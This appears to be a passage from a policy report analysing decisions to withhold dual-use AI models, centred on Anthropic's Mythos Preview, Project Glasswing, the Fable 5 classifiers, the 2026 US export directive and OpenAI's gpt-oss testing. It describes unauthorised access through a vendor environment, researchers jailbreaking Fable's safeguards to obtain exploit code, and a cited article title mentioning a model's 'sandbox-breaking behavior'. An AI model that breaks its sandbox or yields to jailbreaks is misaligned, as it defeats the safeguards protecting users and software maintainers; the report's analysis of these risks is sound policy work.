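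Who could use these abilities also mattered. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, with no count of failed attempts, but withholding makes the most difference for users like these engineers, who could not have written an exploit overnight on their own. It makes less difference for a skilled intelligence agency, which can write exploits without help.

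Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for this work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the abilities came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work, which made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. The Arc Institute could leave viruses out of Evo 2's training data with little effect on the model's performance in the rest of biology. Removing a skill so close to ordinary programming would have been much harder, so Anthropic controlled who could use the model.

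The case for limited release was that defenders needed a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favour defenders in the long run, as fuzzers did. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software large amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to find flaws first. The dangerous period comes before defenders have adapted. Paul Keim of NSABB had hoped that delaying the H5N1 papers would give drug and vaccine developers a similar head start. The value of a head start depends on how long it lasts and how much defenders repair in that time.

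### Project Glasswing and its partners

Besides Anthropic, the first named partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the open-source nonprofit the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

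Choosing partners by how widely their software is used makes sense, because a fix to a common operating system protects everyone who installs it. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

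Access for 200 organisations was still narrow. In the same announcement, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company merged Project Glasswing, which had begun as a closed list, with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access.

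The partners also got a version with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic did not block their requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers, but it monitored them for signs of misuse, from building computer worms to searching for flaws, which is more ambiguous. It planned to block the most dangerous requests in any similarly capable model it released to the public. The safety of the limited release therefore depended mostly on restricting who could use the model.

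### The unauthorised access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. The group gained access through the computer environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. Bloomberg based its report on an unnamed source, documents and a live demonstration by the group.

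Anthropic responded that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity reached beyond its vendors or affected its own systems (also reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*). The group said it acted out of curiosity. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

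Nobody is known to have obtained the weights, so this was a much less serious failure than the LLaMA leak. But Anthropic could cut off only the intruders it knew about, and this group had used the model for two weeks. If the vendor's environment had the same settings as the partners', the intruders would have faced monitoring but no blocks, and the monitoring evidently did not end their access during those two weeks.

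David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of employees at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. With LLaMA, each approved researcher had added to the same risk. Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily a group of hobbyists had succeeded.

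The incident also raised doubts about whom Anthropic had chosen to admit. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had to wait longer for access than a Discord group did (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, 2026). In an earlier lapse, Fortune had learned of the model's existence before the announcement because details of it were in a publicly accessible database.

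### How exclusive the capability was

About three weeks after the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. On the institute's expert-level security tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a network in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10.

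The difference of one run is almost no evidence that one model is more capable than the other. If two models each had a one-in-four chance of completing the attack on any run, about four in five comparisons would show a gap of at least one run. On these tests, Anthropic's lead over at least one competitor had lasted weeks.

Mythos Preview then seems to have regained its lead. The institute later tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. A developer can keep improving a model while withholding it, so a rival that matches the first version may not match the current one.

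In early June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The institute's April result does not contradict this forecast, which concerned many companies and not just OpenAI, but it suggests that Anthropic may have overestimated its lead. The comparison measured what the models could do, not what their developers would let ordinary customers do with them. OpenAI could filter requests to GPT-5.5, but nobody can do this for open-weight models, which lagged further behind.

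AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing software flaws, reported that small models could find the same flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, withholding the model would have kept very little from attackers. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code for the models to examine.

This removes much of the work. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but, as they acknowledge, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. AISLE's small models in effect started from the successful run.

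A test on isolated code can also hide false alarms. A model that called every piece of code faulty would pass unless the testers included sound code. In a program with 1,000 sound files and one faulty file, a model that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the sound files would raise about 50 false alarms for one real flaw, and someone would have to check them all.

AISLE's approach is less artificial than this suggests, because Anthropic also split up the search by directing each copy of Mythos Preview to a different file. A small model that examined every file might therefore find many flaws, and would cost less to run. The remaining difference is that Anthropic's testers did not know which file contained the flaw.

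Semgrep ran a test that contradicted AISLE's claim, but both companies have a commercial interest in the question. AISLE benefits if customers believe that a well-designed tool matters more than access to a restricted model, and Semgrep sells competing software for checking code. An independent test that gave every model whole programs and counted false alarms would be more persuasive than either company's evidence.

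Even if AISLE was right about finding flaws, its result would address only part of Anthropic's case. In May, Anthropic accepted that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Anthropic's stronger evidence concerned exploits, which attackers need to make use of a flaw. Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to produce them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some duplicates may be repeated discoveries by Anthropic's own models, so the figure may overstate how often others found the same flaws. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts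 Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 18 of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed in detail by September already had a fix before Anthropic reported them, so other people were able to find at least some of the flaws the model found.

### Suspicions about cost and publicity

Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, called the company's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer without that competing interest, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust it without releasing details.

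The charge of secrecy is the easiest to answer, because software companies customarily keep a new flaw confidential for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. Publishing details of thousands of unrepaired flaws would have helped criminals. By November, Anthropic (2026) had published lists of flaws whose confidential period was over, naming each affected program. These lists let outsiders check part of the record, though they came months after the claims had made news.

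The charge of seeking publicity is harder to settle. The UK institute's tests and Mozilla's fixes show that the model had real abilities, so the warning had a basis. But a sincere warning about a powerful new model also advertises it, as Shevlane noted about GPT-2.

Another suspicion is that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it cost too much to run for the general public, and cited safety as a more respectable reason. Anthropic said it delayed the release because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. The credits it offered show that it was willing to spend heavily on computing for its partners, but a company short of chips could have made the same offer, because 50 organisations need far less computing than millions of customers. Only Anthropic's internal figures could rule out this motive.

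Outsiders can at least see whether the company later sold an equally capable model without new protection. The answer depends on Mythos Preview's successors, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which became the subject of a US export order in June.

### How many flaws have been fixed

Schneier also complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix. Nobody outside the project can check this for the partners' own software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without any public record. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, but Anthropic gave no total for repairs.

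Some partners have reported how many flaws they found with the model's help. Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had found and fixed 271 in Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 by May, 400 of them high or critical, though not necessarily fixed them. Anthropic reported in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). "Security issues" is a looser category than flaws in a browser, so adding these numbers together would be misleading.

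The record is better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic searched many of these projects itself. Coopersmith (2026) copied the early figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic has since updated them.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
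| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws fixed, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The later figures cover all Claude models, so Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the 629, and the size of that part is unknown. A fix protects only the people who install it, and the table does not show how many have done so.

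The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6 to 12 per cent but remained low. In May Anthropic could fairly point out that most of the 90-day periods had not ended. By November they had ended for every flaw it had reported by May. Even if all 629 repairs had been to those first 1,596 flaws, about 60 per cent would still have had no known fix. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, but neither is likely to account for nearly 1,000 flaws without a known fix.

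VulnCheck's count was lower still, at 217 fixes. KIberblick traced the difference to two of Anthropic's records. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in a detailed public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better estimate of repairs, though it is harder for outsiders to check.

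The main obstacle was human labour. By November, security firms working for Anthropic had examined 6,376 of the suspected flaws, one-sixth of the total, and confirmed 94 per cent of those as real. Of the 5,087 reports that maintainers received, 3,225 had not gone through this check. In May, Anthropic reported that repairing a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

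The model's severity ratings added to the burden. In April, expert contractors agreed exactly with its rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. A larger review in May confirmed only 62 per cent of its high or critical ratings. Garrity found that by September, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. If the partners' total of more than 10,000 serious flaws rests on similar ratings, it is probably too high.

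Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received five findings that the model had labelled as confirmed. After hours of checking, his team accepted one as a low-severity security flaw. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, checks every finding before reporting it and says that projects have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick has an interest in the comparison, and a search of 15 projects is much easier to manage than one of 680, but its results suggest that maintainers can act on reports when someone else has checked them first.

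VulnCheck also looked for attacks, and knew of only two flaws that attackers had used among the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. It concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Few attacks would also be expected if the project had worked, because a flaw that defenders find and repair first is less useful to attackers. The record of GPT-2 was ambiguous for the same reason.

In May Anthropic reported that businesses had also used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Because the code was theirs, they did not have to wait for volunteers, but they did need staff who could make the repairs. Much of the defensive benefit in those weeks therefore came from a model that Anthropic had not withheld.

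Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high-severity and critical flaws, starting in January 2027. A shorter period would warn users sooner and put more pressure on slow companies. But volunteers who cannot meet a 90-day deadline will find a 30-day one even harder, and attackers can read the details of an unrepaired flaw as soon as those details are public.

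## Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the US export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor to the public as Claude Fable 5. It gave its Project Glasswing partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. Fable became available again on 1 July.

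### One model with two sets of safeguards

The two versions differ mainly in their classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from responding. When a classifier flags a request to Fable about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Another classifier looks for distillation, the bulk collection of a model's answers to train a competing model, which might then have similar abilities without the safeguards.

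Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Biologists were affected most, because Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. As evidence of the danger, Anthropic described a test on a virus used in gene therapy. Although not trained for the task, its models were better than specialised protein language models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. The developers of ESM3-open and Evo 2 had weakened such abilities by leaving out training data, whereas Anthropic left the ability in the model and blocked questions that would draw on it.

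In July Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity work that Fable's classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water supplies | Blocks it |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by breaking into it; writing exploits | Blocks it until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
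| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allows much of it, but blocks a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing repairs; studying past flaws | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

In April Anthropic had decided which model to withhold, but with Fable and Mythos it had to decide which uses to withhold and from whom. The second category shows why it had to decide both. A security firm hired to test a bank's defences and a gang trying to rob the bank may send the same request, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot reliably distinguish them. Someone has to check who the user is and whether the bank has agreed to the test.

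The categories also depend on marginal risk. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk otherwise. Anthropic therefore has to move the boundary whenever its competitors' models improve.

This division let millions of people use the model for other work, but it also gave more people a possible route to its dangerous abilities. To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into a restricted computer environment. Every Fable customer already sends requests to a model with those abilities, so a jailbreak may be enough to misuse it. Anthropic was most concerned about a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours of a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report weaknesses), but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.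 Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent all such jailbreaks. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before they were widely used, and it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days to help it do so.

The launch also offers evidence about whether Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview to save money, as some suspected. The company added new protections when it later sold an equally capable model, which supports its stated reason for withholding Preview. However, Fable's price per token was less than half what Glasswing partners had paid for Preview. If the lower price reflected lower running costs, the timing of the launch is consistent with either motive.

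### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to agree that the Pentagon could use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 2 June the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release.

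Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The administration also tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to *Suspending Fable 5 access*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its public statements of 12 and 30 June.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive the first known use of such rules against a particular frontier AI model.

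CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic and from press reports. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Baran, in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), reports that Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers had raised concerns about jailbreaks, and that the department also cited the risk of diversion, meaning the models might reach people who should not have them. Sobhan's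 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the administration was worried about military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

These concerns are serious, but the directive was poorly suited to them. It would have let an American criminal exploit the weakness while denying the model to a hospital in Britain. The department probably chose a nationality rule because export law let it impose one immediately. The Dutch government had relied on an export licence in 2012 for a similar reason.

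### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company obeyed but called the decision a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

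The company's main technical argument was about marginal risk. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws described in Amazon's report. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, Amazon's findings showed no capability that attackers couldn't already get from other models.

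The technique may still have been harmful. Amazon's examples showed some of what the technique could get out of Fable, and a more determined user might have got more. Anthropic concluded from its review that it exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but Anthropic was judging its own product. The company had also been on the other side of this argument in April, when AISLE reported that small models could find the flaws that had made Mythos Preview famous.

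According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

### Restoration in two steps

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 in all, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted filters.

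Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Sobhan reports that Lutnick's letter relied on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The second commitment gave the government influence over models not yet built. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

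Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which interrupted customers' work. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could learn the technique. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. But the companies are drafting a scale that will be used to judge their own failures, so a government would need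 to check their scores.

### The request to OpenAI

In the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

This was a request, not an export order, and it came before general release, so no public users lost a service they depended on. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and might have found even a voluntary request hard to refuse. The request also weakens the theory that the administration was only punishing Anthropic, because a competitor also faced a restriction, though a milder one.

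### Critics and supporters

Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He thought it "cartoonish" either way, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Ball found it inconsistent to favour selling advanced AI chips to China while barring the British from using an American model. Gary Marcus, who often criticises the AI industry, expected the directive to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American laboratories.

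The most direct objection came from more than 100 cybersecurity researchers, who said the ban obstructed legitimate defensive work. The shutdown had also taken Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to repair software, and even the selected American organisations lost access for two weeks. Some European lawmakers described the United States' power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.

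Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. If a company keeps describing its product as a munition, he wrote, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Fable was the model Anthropic had warned about with filters added, so evidence that someone had got past the filters was bound to alarm anyone who had believed the warnings, even though Anthropic could reply that they had been about the model without safeguards. Girnus did not clearly support the ban either. He noted that earlier American attempts to control exports of software, such as encryption software in the 1990s, had mostly failed.

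On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The comparison explains why officials wanted some power to intervene, but it does not show that Amazon's finding justified intervening. Ball also speculated that people who fear AI could destroy humanity, perhaps including some of Anthropic's employees, might welcome the directive because it could slow development.

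### Notice, reasons and appeal

The H5N1 researchers had far more chance to defend their work. NSABB's advice was not binding, the board published its reasons, and the researchers could revise their papers and answer questions in person before the second vote.

Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately and gave no detailed reasons, and got it lifted by negotiating with the department that had issued it. In 2012 the authors also went back to the body that had advised against them, but its members were not government employees and some dissented in public. In June, nobody outside the government and the companies could check whether the weakness was serious or whether the new classifier had fixed it.

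Moving quickly and keeping some details secret make sense because advance notice gives malicious users time to act, and publishing a jailbreak teaches people to use it. Neither reason justifies withholding the details from Anthropic, which needed them to fix the fault. NSABB had also met in private, and its review delayed both H5N1 papers for longer than the Fable dispute lasted.

Because Fable was a hosted model, Anthropic could switch it off within hours, which no journal could do with a published paper. This gives a government a reason to wait until a model is in use and a fault appears before acting, though a shutdown at that point is expensive for businesses that have built their work around the model. A statute could require the government to give the developer written reasons at once and have the decision independently reviewed within days, while still letting it act fast.

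### Access to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos in later versions and widened access to Mythos. In August it began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a service that scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a list of findings or a repair can do much less harm than one who can instruct the model. For the protein-design study, IBBIS instead restricts the output of AI tools that anyone can use. Anthropic's approach is sensible if customers scan only their own code, as intended, because a list of flaws in somebody else's program would still help an attacker.

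In October, Anthropic opened its expanded Cyber Verification Program to applications from security teams. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists the program's three levels as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the Specialized level. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program takes applications from biomedical researchers.

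Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are again one model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two programmes.

| Route in November 2026 | Who can use it | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any customer | General work; weaker models answer many questions on cybersecurity and biology |
| Claude Security | Business customers on the Enterprise plan | Scanning their own code with Mythos 5.2, without direct access to it |
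| Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams | Defensive work and authorised testing |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted researchers | Biomedical research |

Fable has also become less restrictive. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, as Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims could be true if the company removed mostly false alarms, but the number of blocked requests doesn't show whether it did.

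Restricted models are no longer always better than generally available ones at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares models on 1,829 known flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.1, released in September, rediscovered 78.3 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, a generally available model from the same autumn, rediscovered 81.3 per cent when the testers turned off its safeguards. Anthropic could therefore no longer control these abilities by restricting Mythos alone. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Opus and Sonnet models now also block most cybersecurity work unless the user has passed the checks.

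The vetting gives Anthropic and OpenAI commercial power over the security industry. Security companies had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also competed on access to models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026). A firm that fails the vetting may lose customers to one that passes. It therefore matters whether rejected applicants learn the reasons and can dispute them, as they can at IBBIS.

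Anthropic still keeps traffic to both versions for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Eligible customers who already had agreements under which it kept none of their data can continue on those terms for now, including some vetted users of Mythos 5.2. The company plans to replace this exception with automated monitoring of records stored on the customer's own systems. Until then, it will have less evidence if one of these customers, or an intruder using their account, misuses the model.

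## The criteria compared

Six considerations recur in these decisions: how much harm misuse could do, how directly the item would enable it, whether equivalents already existed, whether defenders would benefit, whether anyone could limit access to suitable people, and whether the decision-maker could take the item back. In the table, "stated" means the decision-makers publicly gave the criterion as a reason. "Implied" means their actions or a related argument depended on it, and "absent" means they left it out of their main public explanations. Some marks are judgement calls, especially between "implied" and "absent". The table also includes gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 after estimating the worst that people could do with them.

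| Decision | Severity of harm | Directness | Existing equivalents | Benefit to defenders | Feasibility of restricted access | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza papers published, 2005 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied | Absent |
| Milk-supply paper published, 2005 | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| H5N1 redaction advised, 2011 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Implied |
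| H5N1 publication advised, 2012 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| "Type H" toxin sequence redacted, 2013 | Stated | Stated | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Horsepox paper published, 2018 | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent |
| GPT-2 released in stages, 2019 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Llama 2 34B withheld, 2023 | Absent | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
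| AlphaFold 3 offered through a server, 2024 | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied | Absent |
| ESM3-open filtered and released, 2024 | Implied | Stated | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Evo 2 filtered and released, 2025 | Implied | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| gpt-oss released, 2025 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated |
| VibeVoice code removed, 2025 | Implied | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied |
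| Protein-design data restricted, 2025 | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| Claude Mythos Preview withheld, 2026 | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export order, 2026 | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |

Decision-makers drew opposite conclusions from the existence of equivalents. For the 1918 virus and horsepox, known methods were a reason to publish. NSABB noted in March 2012 that both H5N1 groups had used well-known techniques, but concluded that other laboratories would probably try similar experiments and that guidelines were needed before they did. Anthropic was thinking about equivalents that did not exist yet. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a draft announcement of Mythos Preview, leaked before the launch, that predicted "an upcoming wave of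 models" able to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. Withholding achieves little if an equivalent is already available, but a delay may be valuable if one is a year away and defenders use the time.

The benefit to defenders also supported openness in one case and restriction in the other. The people who watch for new influenza strains work all over the world, which favoured publication. A few companies maintain much of the world's most widely used software, so Anthropic could give "their defenders a head start" by keeping the model from everyone else. This reasoning is weaker for the many volunteers who maintain smaller programs.

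Few of those who decided to publish considered restricted access. OpenAI did in 2019, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes a trade-off between having more partners and the risk that hacking or a leak would release a model early. This problem later arose with LLaMA and Mythos Preview. OpenAI also found that each agreement took extensive negotiation, and suggested vetting people once for access to several models. Anthropic's verification programmes now work roughly this way.

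The Llama 2 row is almost empty because Meta's only stated reason was that it had not finished testing. None of the six criteria covers that reason, and a developer can give it without claiming the model is dangerous.

### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

OpenAI gave a similar reason in July 2025, when it postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company needed to run more safety tests and that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as Gizmodo reported. He gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The delay lasted 25 days, until OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

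OpenAI had reasons to want the release. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, described it as a way to get off the "wrong side of history" on openness while keeping the company's most valuable technology secret. OpenAI kept its stronger models on its own computers.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as supplied, did not reach the danger level the company calls "High". In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also concluded that malicious users could not alter the model enough to reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and that its release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the tests behind the first of these two conclusions.

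*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares a worst-case version of the larger model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High. The worst-case version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It never did better than o3 in cybersecurity, and neither model could complete the harder simulated attacks without hints.

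The worst-case version scored closer to other developers' open-weight models. It was generally the best of them in biology, but on most tests at least one existing model came near it. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about three to five points higher than a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public.

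OpenAI's researchers had not prepared worst-case versions of the competing models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much risk gpt-oss added. But they acknowledged that they might have underestimated what a determined group could get from gpt-oss. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. The researchers warned developers to consider absolute risk as well, since small increases can add up.

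OpenAI applied a stricter limit to gpt-oss than to a hosted model. In July it had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High capability in biology, with safeguards it could monitor and change. For gpt-oss, it asked what the model could do after someone had removed the safeguards. Of the cases in the table, this is the clearest example of reversibility changing how much capability a developer will release.

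OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biology material in the training data, but this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. The more thorough filters used for ESM3-open and Evo 2 clearly weakened those models' performance on viruses.

### Where the comparison with publication fails

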